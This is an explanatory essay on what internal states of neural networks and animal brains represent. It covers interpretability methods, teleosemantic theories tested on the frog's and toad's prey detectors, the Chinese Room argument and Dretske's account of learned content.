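# Neural features: what they mean for the system and what people call them

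## What it means for an internal state to mean something

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through internal states, which are firing nerve cells in an animal's brain or changing numbers in a computer. Researchers look for states that vary with something recognisable, such as an edge, a face or a chess piece, and name them after it, which amounts to a claim about what the states mean. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether such a state has that meaning for the network itself, or any meaning at all. The question is now a practical one in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks produce their outputs.

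A hypothetical example shows why it is difficult to say what an internal state means. Suppose engineers train an image classifier on photographs that people have labeled "dog", "sheep", "sofa" and so on, and most of the dogs are standing on lawns. A researcher finds a unit (a single number that the network computes for each picture) that has a high value for pictures of dogs on grass. When the value is high, the score for the output "dog" goes up. She labels the unit "dog". A colleague points out that "grass" fits the same pictures about as well. Someone else sets the unit to a high value while the network is processing a photograph of a teapot, gets the answer "dog", and proposes the name "say dog".

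More pictures would narrow the choice. If the unit's activation stayed high for a dog on a sofa and low for an empty lawn, "grass" would look like a poor name. But suppose the activation goes halfway up for both, and most of the way up for a sheep in a field. The unit could be a dog detector that responds to sheep by mistake, or a good detector of animals on grass, and we can't tell which from the activations alone.

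### Vehicle, content and label

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, here the unit's value. The content is what the vehicle represents, a condition that the picture can match or fail to match. Martínez (2025) explains in *Mental Representation* that one can talk about vehicles without deciding what content they carry, or whether they carry any; researchers usually tell vehicles apart by their effects on later processing. The label, the word in the researcher's notes, is her guess at the content. It comes from a vocabulary that people developed for their own purposes, and it can be too broad or wrong without changing how the unit works.

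"Dog" and "say dog" also describe different kinds of content. Martínez distinguishes indicative content, which informs whatever receives it, from imperative content, which gets the receiver to do something. If a picture contains no dog, "dog" is false, whereas "say dog" may be a bad instruction but can't be false. Some states may have both kinds of content, so the two names could both be correct.

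Interpretability researchers tend to use the word "feature" both for what does the representing and for what is represented. The online essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers, by Olah and colleagues (2020) and Elhage and colleagues (2022), in which a feature is sometimes a thing inside the network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes a thing in the picture, such as a dog's snout. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing vehicle from content to avoid this confusion, because the distinction separates the question of what a model represents from the question of which part of it does the representing. From here on, "feature" means a unit inside the network, or a combination of units, that researchers treat as one variable.

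"Feature attribution" also has two senses. In machine learning it commonly means scoring how much each part of an input contributed to an output. For example, a heat map over the photograph might show that the lawn contributed more than the dog to the answer "dog". In this report it means assigning content to an internal feature, which Williams and colleagues call content ascription.

### Reading a state and changing it

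Most artificial networks compute in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that an input produces at a given layer are its activations, one for each unit. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, several thousand activations fix a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction in that space gives each unit a fixed weight, and its strength is the weighted sum of the activations. If two units have activations of 3 and 1, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Williams and colleagues report that many researchers now suspect networks spread what they encode across many units, in directions almost at right angles to one another. If so, the vehicle of "dog" may be a direction that corresponds to no single unit.

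A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen property off the activations, such as whether the picture contains grass. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train, without choosing a property in advance, to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary it learns. People or other models then look at which inputs activate each direction and name it.

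Probes and SAEs let researchers observe an internal state but not change it. In an intervention, the researcher changes the state, for example by setting it to zero or replacing it with its value from a different picture, and measures what changes downstream. Steering is an intervention meant to push the output a particular way.

Observation and intervention support different claims about what an internal state means. The weakest claim is that the state carries information. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) gives the example of a thermometer whose alcohol column is 3.5 centimetres high. That height makes it probable that the air is at 10°C, and so carries the information that it is. In general, a state A carries the information that a condition B holds when P(B | A) is greater than P(B). A single state can carry many pieces of information in this sense. The same column also carries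 the information that the temperature is between 5 and 15°C, and high activation of the unit in the classifier raises the probability of a dog, an animal, grass, daylight and a photographer standing outdoors.

Information is decodable when an outside reader, such as a probe, can recover it. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example that if the activations at some layer predict whether a language model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may not compute refusal, however, since an earlier layer may hold something else that affects both the activations and the answer. They also point to cases in which a probe detects a property accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour.

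A system uses a state only if a consumer, meaning a later part of the system, reads the state and acts on it. Martínez gives a tree stump as a contrasting case. The rings carry information about the tree's age, and a forester can decode it, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. The natural test for use is to intervene on the state, and Baker and colleagues have a three-level scheme for grading such claims about the brain. The teapot experiment passes this test because the intervention changed the output. It doesn't show which of the many things the unit carries information about matters to that use.

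### Why correlation leaves no room for error

A theory of content has to allow for representations that are wrong, such as a belief that there is a cat in the garden when the animal is a fox. The simplest causal theory, in which a state means whatever causes it, does not. Martínez offers this rule as a toy, and nobody has defended it. If a sheep in a field increases the activation of the classifier's unit, the rule includes sheep among the things the unit means. The unit's content is then "dog or sheep", so its response to the sheep was not a mistake. Any other apparent error disappears in the same way because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the occurrence of the error is enough to turn it into a non-error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

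Replacing causes with correlations does not help much. If a state means whatever it correlates with most strongly, then, as Ryder points out, its meaning includes ideal viewing conditions. The classifier's unit might then mean "dog, side-on, on a lawn, in good light", which nobody would take it to mean. If a weaker correlation is enough, the unit's meaning includes sheep again.

Another repair counts only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Tree rings show a tree's age if the weather was ordinary, but a bad drought makes them misleading. Somebody has to decide what is normal, though, and Martínez objects that if the scientists decide, the theory describes what the state represents for them. A theory of what the state represents for the system that contains it would need a standard of normality that comes from the system itself.

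By the labels people gave a classifier's training photographs, the answer "dog" is wrong for a photograph of a sheep, but that error alone doesn't show that a unit inside the classifier was wrong. If the unit means "grass", it correctly indicated the field in the photograph, and the fault lies in how the later layers use it.

### What might fix the content

Informational theories hold that an internal state gets its meaning from what causes it, much as a thermometer's reading depends on temperature, but they add a condition to exclude unwanted causes. Some count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, while others require the state to depend by law on one particular property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that no such condition is generally accepted, and that there is a recurring suspicion that the proposed ones presuppose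 the meaning they are supposed to explain.

Teleosemantic theories define error in terms of function. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a sound, so it malfunctions if it stops pumping but not if it merely stops thumping audibly. Similarly, a beaver's tail-slap means danger because diving for cover in response has benefited other beavers when there was danger, and a slap when there is no danger is a false alarm. Several teleosemantic theorists hold that learning can establish functions, as natural selection does, so the approach might apply to trained networks. They disagree about whether a state's content is determined by the system that produces it or the system that uses it, and the frog is the standard example in that dispute.

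On structural accounts, internal states have content as a group, like the parts of a map, because the relations among them match the relations among the things they stand for. A single unit would then mean very little on its own. One would have to check whether the network's states for dogs, wolves and lorries are related to one another in roughly the way that dogs, wolves and lorries are.

On functional-role accounts, a state's meaning depends on all its causes and effects within the system, including the outputs it leads to. The unit would mean "dog" if it received input from detectors of fur and muzzles and contributed to the network's dog-related processing and outputs. Error is also hard to explain on these accounts, because if a state's role is just what it is disposed to do, it cannot have that role and fail to perform it.

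The remaining view is that nothing in the system fixes the content, because content is an interpreter's gloss. Egan (2026), in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, holds that the vehicles and their causal organisation are real and explain the system's behaviour. Theorists describe informally what the vehicles represent, choosing the description to suit a purpose, and a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to that description. An engineer investigating wrong answers on photographs of fields might then label the unit "grass", and another who wants to control the output might label it "say dog", without contradicting each other.

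Egan's position has critics. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, see a tension between realism about vehicles and pragmatism about content. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of brain research.

### Borrowed meaning, and consciousness

An older distinction in philosophy also concerns whether a state's meaning belongs to the system or to its users. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality, since its sentences are about Paris only because people write and read them that way. A thought about Paris seems to have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on an interpreter. Ryder gives the reason for believing in original intentionality. If every representation needed an interpreter, the interpreter's own thoughts would need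 another, and so on without end.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, describe a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain state, Q, and when a slug does the same, we call that a mistake. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 were made in American mints on the same stock as quarters, and the machine cannot distinguish the two. Its mechanism has not changed, but the balboa is now the right coin and the American quarter counts as a slug. The purpose of the machine's owners therefore determines whether Q is a quarter-detecting state.

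Q's consumer, the mechanism that accepts the coin, works identically in both countries, so having a consumer does not by itself show that a state has a definite content of its own. Believers in original intentionality, such as Searle, who made the Chinese Room argument, would deny that Q really means anything. Dennett and Haugeland think it most promising to deny that human thoughts have original intentionality in any special sense either.

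Consciousness is a further question, and the word has more than one sense. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls a state phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, emphasizes Block's word "poised", which means that the content must be ready for these uses, whether or not it is actually used.

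The classifier's unit plausibly has neither kind of consciousness. It contributes to a score, but the network cannot reason about it or report it, and few people would think that a high value feels like anything. Under teleosemantic, structural and functional-role accounts, the unit could still have content, because none of them requires experience. Anyone who thinks that real meaning requires conscious understanding must therefore reject these accounts or add something to them.

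The same three questions apply to a cell in a frog's eye and to a direction in a language model. First, what does the state respond to when the inputs include cases that fit one candidate name but not another, such as the dog on the sofa and the empty lawn? Second, how does its consumer use it, and what must be true of the world for that use to succeed? Third, what does the human label add to those findings, or hide?

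## The frog's "bug detector"

Philosophers who disagree about content often test their theories on the frog because its vision is simple and its mistakes are easy to produce. A frog hunts by sight but notices only things that move. It will starve surrounded by motionless food, but it will leap at nearly any small object that moves like an insect or a worm, including a dangled scrap of meat. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues found in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that the eye does part of this selecting before any signal reaches the brain.

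### What the optic nerve responds to

Earlier physiologists had shone small spots of light on the frog's retina and sorted the fibres of the optic nerve by whether they fired when the light went on, went off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots were a poor test for an eye that might respond to shapes and movements. They held a frog still in front of a grey aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move small objects across its inner surface. As the objects moved, they recorded the firing of single fibres, either in the nerve or at their endings in the tectum, the part of the midbrain that receives them.

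Almost all the fibres belonged to one of four groups. Contrast detectors fired when a sharp edge entered a small patch of the visual field, and went on firing if it stayed there. Convexity detectors fired for small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. Moving-edge detectors fired for any moving edge, and dimming detectors fired when the light dimmed. None of these responses depended much on how bright the surroundings were.

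The researchers found the convexity detectors the most remarkable. Each of these fibres fired while an object 3° wide or less (under a centimetre at the distance of the hemisphere) crossed its field. If the object stopped inside the field, the fibre could keep firing for a long time, until a tenth of a second of darkness stopped it. A fibre with a 7° field did not respond to a dark square 8° on a side when the square entered side first, but it responded well when a corner entered first. The fibres responded better to jerky movement than to smooth movement, and hardly at all to objects lighter than the background.

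Another test used a large colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. When the researchers waved the picture at a distance of about seven inches from the eye, the fibre did not respond. When they kept the picture still and used a magnet to move a fly-sized object, 1° wide, across it, the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the response disappeared.

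Mixed cases like these, which the dog classifier also needed, rule out "dark", "edge" and "movement" as names for the fibre, because each of those was present in at least one test where the fibre did not respond.

The researchers named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most, and they called this one "net convexity detectors". In their last paragraph they admit that they had been "tempted" to call the fibres "bug perceivers", and they end by asking whether one could better describe "a system for detecting an accessible bug". They were right to be cautious, because a plain black disc excited the fibres strongly and the recordings gave no reason to prefer "bug" to "small dark moving thing". The frog also lay still throughout, so the recordings showed what the fibres respond to but not how the frog acts on their signals. The case for "bug" rested on the common knowledge that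 frogs catch and eat insects.

### Food, or a small dark moving thing?

In the version philosophers usually discuss, the frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the signal makes the frog dart out its tongue. The main candidates for the signal's content are "bug", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing". Which signals are mistakes depends on which of these is right. Suppose someone flicks a lead pellet past a frog and the frog snaps at it. The signal is false if it means "bug" or "frog food", and true if it means "small dark moving thing". A signal triggered by a dangled scrap of meat would be false only if it meant "bug".

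Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, starts from the signal's consumer, which in the frog is the mechanism that launches the tongue. Its function is to feed the frog, because natural selection preserved it for feeding earlier frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her rule: the signal represents whatever it had to correspond to for the mechanism to do its job on past occasions. Here that is frog food, since a pellet would have produced the same tongue movement but would not have fed the frog.

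In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives this kind of rule a general form. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. In the frog, R is the signal, B is the flick of the tongue and E is getting food, so the signal represents that food is within reach.

C need not be what usually causes R. Papineau's example is the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. If monkeys respond to a call in a way that suits an approaching eagle, the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. A false alarm only makes the monkeys glance up, but a true one may save a life, and only the true alarms explain why the call exists. Papineau also holds that a consumer interprets a signal by acting on it and doesn't also have to think about what it means. This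 stops the regress of interpreters without appealing to consciousness.

Karen Neander bases content on the system that produces the signal. On her view, a sensory state represents whatever natural selection favoured the visual system for responding to, and selection can only have favoured a sensitivity that earlier frogs had. A frog's eye is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, not to nutritional value or whether an animal is a fly, so the content is roughly "something small, dark and moving". The visual system also responds to the light that travels from the object to the eye, and Neander adds a condition that excludes the light from the content. Selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the object.

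On Neander's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no visual mistake, but its signal would be false if something large and looming set it off. Frogs with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

Paul Pietroski invented a story in which the two rules disagree more sharply. His imaginary kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because of this protection. The state therefore has the content "no snorf here" under Millikan's rule and "red" under Neander's. Pietroski points out that if somebody planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach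 it. Millikan still accepts the content her rule assigns, although the example looks bad for it.

### What the toad research changes

These arguments simplify the frog by supposing that one detector sets off its tongue. In her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, Neander instead used research on toads, which catch prey in a very similar way and whose brains the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert and others had studied closely. Egan summarises the findings in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*. A toad turns towards things that look like worms, meaning things of constant width and varying length that move along their long axis. Three kinds of cell in the retina respond to moving stimuli in different ways, but none has a response pattern that matches the toad's behaviour. The match appears only in the tectum, in a class of cells called T5-2. The firing of these cells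 directly causes the toad to turn towards the target, and neuroethologists regard it as the closest thing to the recognition of prey.

Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* (2018) describes the circuit, following Ewert. Two types of retinal cell, R2 and R3, send signals to T5-1 cells in the tectum, which excite the T5-2 cells. R3 and a third type, R4, send signals to TH3 cells, which inhibit the T5-2 cells. Whether a T5-2 cell fires for a given shape depends on how strong the excitation is compared with the inhibition.

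So the toy example placed the representation in the wrong cells and described the stimulus imprecisely. The best candidates for the toad's representation of prey are the T5-2 cells in the brain, several steps after the fibres that Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call bug perceivers. These cells respond to a worm-like shape moving lengthwise, which is more specific than "small, dark and moving". Each cell covers its own part of the visual field, so its firing also carries information about where the target is.

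The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* is a natural version of the lead pellet. Collier cites a finding by Ewert and colleagues that this worm, which tastes bad to toads but does them little harm, makes T5-2 cells fire and starts the toad's prey-catching behaviour. Egan notes that real toad food doesn't make the cells fire if it doesn't look like a moving worm. Egan concludes that "moving worm-like stimulus" describes what the cells respond to, while "prey" and "toad food" describe it only loosely, and that Neander has won the argument with other teleosemantic theorists.

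A defender of the view that T5-2 firing means "prey" can reply that the red earthworm causes a false alarm and a motionless beetle causes a miss. A list of what makes a cell fire can't by itself show which firings are errors. Neander therefore needs another argument that "worm-like" is the right content, and she appeals to scientists' explanations.

### Which content the biologists use

Peter Schulte had proposed a similar standard in *How Frogs See the World* (2012). He suggested checking whether a theory's contents fit the best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour, instead of relying on philosophers' intuitions about what a frog represents. He argued that Millikan's theory fails this test because it wrongly leaves the properties of being small, dark and moving out of the content and wrongly includes the property of being frog food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of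 Philosophy, the worry is that on mainstream theories of vision an animal represents an object's surface features before any deeper property, such as its value as food, while on Millikan's theory a frog could represent the deeper property alone.

Millikan had already answered related complaints. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it. Nutritiousness is invisible, so it can't cause a visual state, but she asks how a tortoise could think that there is chow in a certain direction except through a state caused by some other property. If she is right, the frog's eye can be unable to detect food as such and its signal can still represent "frog food".

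Millikan also faced the objection that her rule gives the signal absurdly detailed content. Snapping at a fly did an ancestral frog no good if the fly was infected or a crow stood nearby. If the signal means whatever was true when snapping helped the frog, it should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the signal could have that content only if the frog's visual system had the function of tracking those conditions. That would require something at the eye to carry information about infections and crows, and nothing does.

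Withrington argues in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that this reply fails, using another of Millikan's examples. Millikan holds that the male hoverfly's mate detector represents female hoverflies. Neander objected that on Millikan's rule it should represent fertile females, since only matings with them helped to spread the detector. Millikan uses "sensitive" to mean only "correlated", and on the occasions that mattered for selection the detector was also correlated with fertility. To exclude fertility from what the detector represents, she would need to say that fertility plays no part in causing it to fire, and then she would be using Neander's rule. The same requirement would threaten her claim that the frog's detector represents "frog food".

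The biologists' explanations may not support Neander and Schulte either. Withrington reread the studies they rely on, by Ewert and by David Ingle, and found that both scientists write about the recognition of prey. Ewert describes a toad as interpreting an artificial stimulus "as a prey animal". On Withrington's reading, the toad recognises a prey animal, shape and movement explain how it does so, and nutrition explains why the ability evolved. Schulte's test would then rule out both "frog food" and "small dark moving thing" as accounts of what the animal recognises. Withrington allows that scientists might still need contents of that kind to describe the individual steps of visual processing.

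Withrington (2024), in *Frogs recognize prey*, combines Millikan's and Neander's rules in what he calls a causal-behavioural teleosemantics. What a state represents must make the behaviour the state guides beneficial, as Millikan requires, and must also be among the state's causes, as Neander requires. Nutritiousness seems to fail the causal requirement. Being small, dark and moving seems to fail the benefit requirement, because a pellet can have all three features without doing the frog any good. A prey animal meets both requirements, since it sets off the signal and catching it feeds the frog.

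Much depends on how one describes the cause of the frog's signal. A cricket triggers it by being small and moving, and a moving pellet of the same size would also trigger it. On Neander's principles, this shows that the frog is sensitive to those features and that it makes no difference whether the cricket is prey. Withrington answers that animals always recognise things by some of their features. People recognise friends by their faces and can be fooled by a twin, but nobody infers that they recognise only faces.

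### Whether the explanation needs a history

Egan prefers Neander's description of T5-2 cells to the other teleosemantic candidates, but she rejects the theory behind it. She argues that to explain how a toad recognises prey, a scientist has to find the cells responsible and establish exactly what makes them fire. Both tasks concern the toad as it is now. Egan thinks Neander is almost certainly right that natural selection adapted these pathways and that growth and learning adjusted them. But nobody can say what selection favoured the cells for until somebody has mapped their responses, and by then the explanation of the toad's ability is essentially complete. In Egan's view, teleosemantic theorists therefore have the order of explanation backwards. She also thinks the explanation could do without content, which fits her wider view that content is a gloss on the causal facts.

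This is hard to dispute as a description of what physiologists do. Ewert could trace the connections from R2, R3 and R4 cells without knowing the toad's evolutionary history.

Neander could answer with the brain-damaged frog. An explanation that mentions only present dispositions has the same trouble with malfunction that functional-role accounts have with error. The frog with the damaged thalamus snaps at hands. (In a toad, such damage might remove the inhibition from TH3 cells, which would explain why almost anything triggers the response.) A list of the frog's present sensitivities and their effects would describe a frog with an unusually wide range of targets. To say that something has gone wrong, we need a standard that the damaged mechanism no longer meets, and the history of selection provides one.

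Egan bases her own standard of error on computation. Suppose researchers interpret a device as an adder. If it is in states they read as 57 and 43, it should go into the state they read as 100. If it goes into the state for 99 instead, it has miscalculated, whatever its history. Researchers could apply the same standard to the toad once they had specified what its visual circuit computes.

The two sides are answering different questions, though. Egan's standard depends on an interpretation of the device, so researchers can use it to identify when the device departs from the computation they have attributed to it. It isn't obvious that they can also use it to decide what counts as an error for the toad, which was the reason for looking beyond the scientist's idea of normal conditions. Selection history does provide a standard that belongs to the toad, but other sources are possible. The Stanford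 Encyclopedia describes theories by Nanay and Piccinini that define a trait's function by what it would contribute to the animal's fitness, or by what traits of its kind regularly contribute to goals such as survival. On those theories, the damaged frog is malfunctioning because snapping at its own legs does not help it to live, and its distant ancestors matter much less or not at all.

### How far use narrows the content

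Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, distinguishes two ways in which a teleosemantic theory can fail to settle on a single content. His example is the dragonfly. It has neurons that fire when a small target moves in a particular direction, and they steer it towards its prey, which it catches about 95% of the time. We can assume for simplicity that it eats only mosquitoes. Some rival contents lie on the causal path between the mosquito and the neurons, such as the pattern of light that a passing mosquito produces on the eye. Millikan's rule excludes these because the dragonfly's motor system needed a mosquito, not a pattern of light.

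Other rivals are properties of the mosquito itself. It was nutritious, small enough to catch and not poisonous. Each of these facts helps explain why catching it was good for the dragonfly, so we can't choose among them by looking at the consumer.

The same problem arises with the frog. Its detector responded to small dark moving things, which helped the frog catch them, and so eat, survive and reproduce. Natural selection favoured the detector because of this whole sequence. Neander takes the detector's content from the beginning of the sequence and Millikan takes it from further along. Each has a principled reason for stopping where she does, but the frog's history includes both stages.

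One response is to include every candidate property in the signal's content. Nicholas Agar proposes that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Artiga objects that, on such a theory, dragonflies would represent black, non-poisonous, nutritious, fitness-enhancing mosquitoes, and no scientist attributes contents like that to them. Collier assigns T5-2 firing only two contents, "wormy" and "prey", because the cells have the function of varying with both. "Wormy" explains how the visual circuit processes what is in front of the toad, and "prey" explains why lunging at it is appropriate. Ewert's writing gives this some support, since he treats worm-like objects as explicitly represented and prey as implicit in the features they share.

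Others accept that there is no single right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bergman (2021) compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that there are good reasons to think it does not extend to human beliefs. He also points out that indeterminacy would explain why theorists still disagree about the frog. This seems the most plausible reading of the case so far. The theorists mostly agree about what the frog's cells respond to and what the frog does next, so more recordings would be unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

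The indeterminacy has limits. A signal that makes the frog dart its tongue at a spot in front of it does not mean "predator", whatever a researcher calls it, because that would be a disastrous response to a predator. Nor does it mean "flowers and grass", which the frog's eye does not respond to. These limits come from the frog's eyes and behaviour, and they would hold even if nobody had ever recorded from its optic nerve. But they do not settle whether the signal means "bug", "food" or "small dark thing moving against the background", because a fly the frog catches is all three, and the flick of the tongue is equally successful under each description.

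## The Chinese Room and meaning without understanding

The theories about the frog's signal don't depend on whether the frog understands what it sees, but the philosopher John Searle made understanding the central issue for computers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle responded to claims about a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program of this kind could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't stated in the story. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

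Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is alone in a locked room. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing others back. Unknown to him, these people call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. He eventually follows the rules so well that his answers could pass for a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. The argument can be set out as follows:

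1. If running the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran the program would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle, in the room, does not understand Chinese.
4. Therefore, running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

People use the room to support three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nothing in the room has the conscious experience of understanding the story. The second is that the symbols have no meaning for the room, so nothing in its own workings makes the symbol for "hamburger" about hamburgers. The third is that whatever meaning the symbols have comes from the people who write the program and read the answers.

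Searle argued in 1980 that computers understand nothing and that their apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of programmers and users. By 2010 he was also stating the conclusion in terms of consciousness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the original argument doesn't directly support this shift.

### The systems reply and the robot reply

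Few critics think the man in the room understands Chinese. The systems reply rejects premise 2 on the grounds that the man is only one part of what runs the program. The whole system also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and it may understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To the objection that a Chinese-speaking subsystem has formed in his head, Searle replies that this subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", while the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers. He adds that if input, output and a program were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, since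 it can also be described as processing information.

The memorising version assumes that if the man doesn't understand something, no system inside him does. But people don't know what many of the systems in their own brains are doing. The philosopher David Cole made a related point by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons would wrongly find it implausible that together they produced someone who understood English. The stomach example is a better objection, but it works only against theories on which running a program is sufficient for understanding. A theory that also requires a consumer and a standard of error has a reason to treat digestion differently.

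Supporters of the robot reply would connect the program to the world by putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols depend on what is in front of the robot and guide what it does. Searle says they concede his main point by adding causal relations with the outside world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this, and he understands no more than before.

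This answer shows that the man learns nothing from the new connections, but it doesn't show that the symbols still lack content. None of the main theories of content requires the part that passes on a signal to know where the signal came from. The man in the robot is in much the same position as an R2 cell in a toad's retina, which doesn't know that it is responding to a worm or that the tectum will use its signals to turn the toad towards the worm.

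The argument therefore best supports the claim about conscious understanding, since few people would expect a rule book and some paper to have experiences. It doesn't establish that the symbols have no meaning for the room. That may well be true of Searle's original room, but it would be because the symbols were never connected to restaurants and no learning gave them a use outside the exchange of symbols. A robot or a trained network might differ in both respects. The argument also doesn't establish that all the meaning is borrowed, because that claim needs the further premise that the system has none of its own.

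Searle later gave a more general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls a derivation from axioms. He argued that programs are purely formal, minds have contents, and formal rules alone are not sufficient for content, so programs are not sufficient for minds. Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in 1990 that the premise about formal rules assumes what Searle needed to prove. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark because the waves oscillate far too slowly to be visible, and the Churchlands thought the Chinese Room might mislead our intuitions similarly.

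### The thirsty lawn and the connection principle

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle distinguished three ways of talking about intentionality. A thirsty person's desire to drink has intrinsic intentionality, his term for original intentionality, while the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" ("I am very thirsty") has derived intentionality. A dry lawn that a gardener calls thirsty behaves a little as though it wanted water, but it has only "as if" intentionality, which Searle did not consider a kind of intentionality.

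A thermostat "thinks" the room is cold only in the figurative sense that a lawn is "thirsty." The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle objected that, if so, the study of mind could no longer explain how minds differ from thermostats and livers.

Searle also had to explain how an unconscious belief differs from the state of a lawn. A sleeping woman still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, although she isn't thinking about it. His answer, the connection principle, was that an unconscious state is mental only if it is in principle accessible to consciousness. Her belief qualifies because she could wake up and think it. Searle treated the reflex that keeps our eyes steady when we turn our heads as a physical process with no mental content, because it can't become conscious even in principle.

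Searle's argument starts from aspectual shape, as he called it. A man who has never heard of H2O can want water without wanting H2O, even though the same glass would satisfy both desires. Searle thought that facts about neurons and behaviour could never fully determine which of the two he wants. But while the desire is unconscious, it exists only as a state of his neurons. Searle concluded that it must be a desire for water because it can cause a conscious desire for water.

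The frog's signal raises a similar problem, because recordings and behaviour fit more than one description of it. On Searle's view, only a possible conscious state could determine whether the signal means "bug" or "small dark moving thing". But the principle depends on a capacity to cause a conscious state, and that capacity is itself a fact about neurons. If facts about neurons can't determine aspectual shape, it is unclear why this one could. A state also doesn't always share the content of what it causes. For example, a drop in body fluid can cause a conscious desire for water without itself being about water.

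The principle would exclude most of the states that interpretability researchers name, unless the networks could be conscious of them. Experiments on which internal states Claude can report would be more direct evidence about Block's access consciousness than about the experience Searle had in mind.

### How learning gives a state a job

Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished minds from thermostats differently. He asked how a state's meaning could help explain what an animal does. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing does not contribute to the breaking. If the meaning of a brain state were equally irrelevant to its effects, that meaning would not help explain the animal's behavior.

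A simple thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools, the strip closes a switch and the furnace starts. Dretske called the cooling a triggering cause, because it explains why the furnace starts when it does. A structuring cause explains why the strip controls a furnace rather than a doorbell. Here the structuring cause is an engineer, who knew that the strip's shape indicates temperature and connected it to the furnace for that reason. The fact that the strip indicates temperature explains the wiring only through what the engineer knew and wanted.

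An animal's internal states can acquire functions through learning, without an engineer. Suppose a young bird eats a butterfly with orange and black wings and becomes violently sick. A state in its visual system already responded to such wings, but didn't make the bird avoid them. After the illness, the same state makes the bird refuse similar butterflies. The connection formed because the state indicated something that made birds sick. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* explains Dretske's proposal that this recruitment gives the state the function of representing whatever it was recruited for indicating. The state can therefore misrepresent, as when the bird later refuses a harmless butterfly with the same wings.

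Dretske did not extend this explanation to inborn reflexes. He argued that a moth dives away from a bat because of its genes, not because the moth itself has learned what its internal signal indicates. Millikan and Neander, by contrast, held that natural selection fixes the content of such signals.

Buckner sees a dilemma in Dretske's use of "indicate". Let N be the internal state and F the condition it indicates. If indication requires a perfect correlation during learning, P(F | N) = 1, the state's content is fairly definite, but the state can't be wrong until the animal leaves the conditions in which it learned. This doesn't fit real learners, which make mistakes throughout training. If P(F | N) can be less than 1, errors are possible, but the state indicates too many things, as the frog's signal did.

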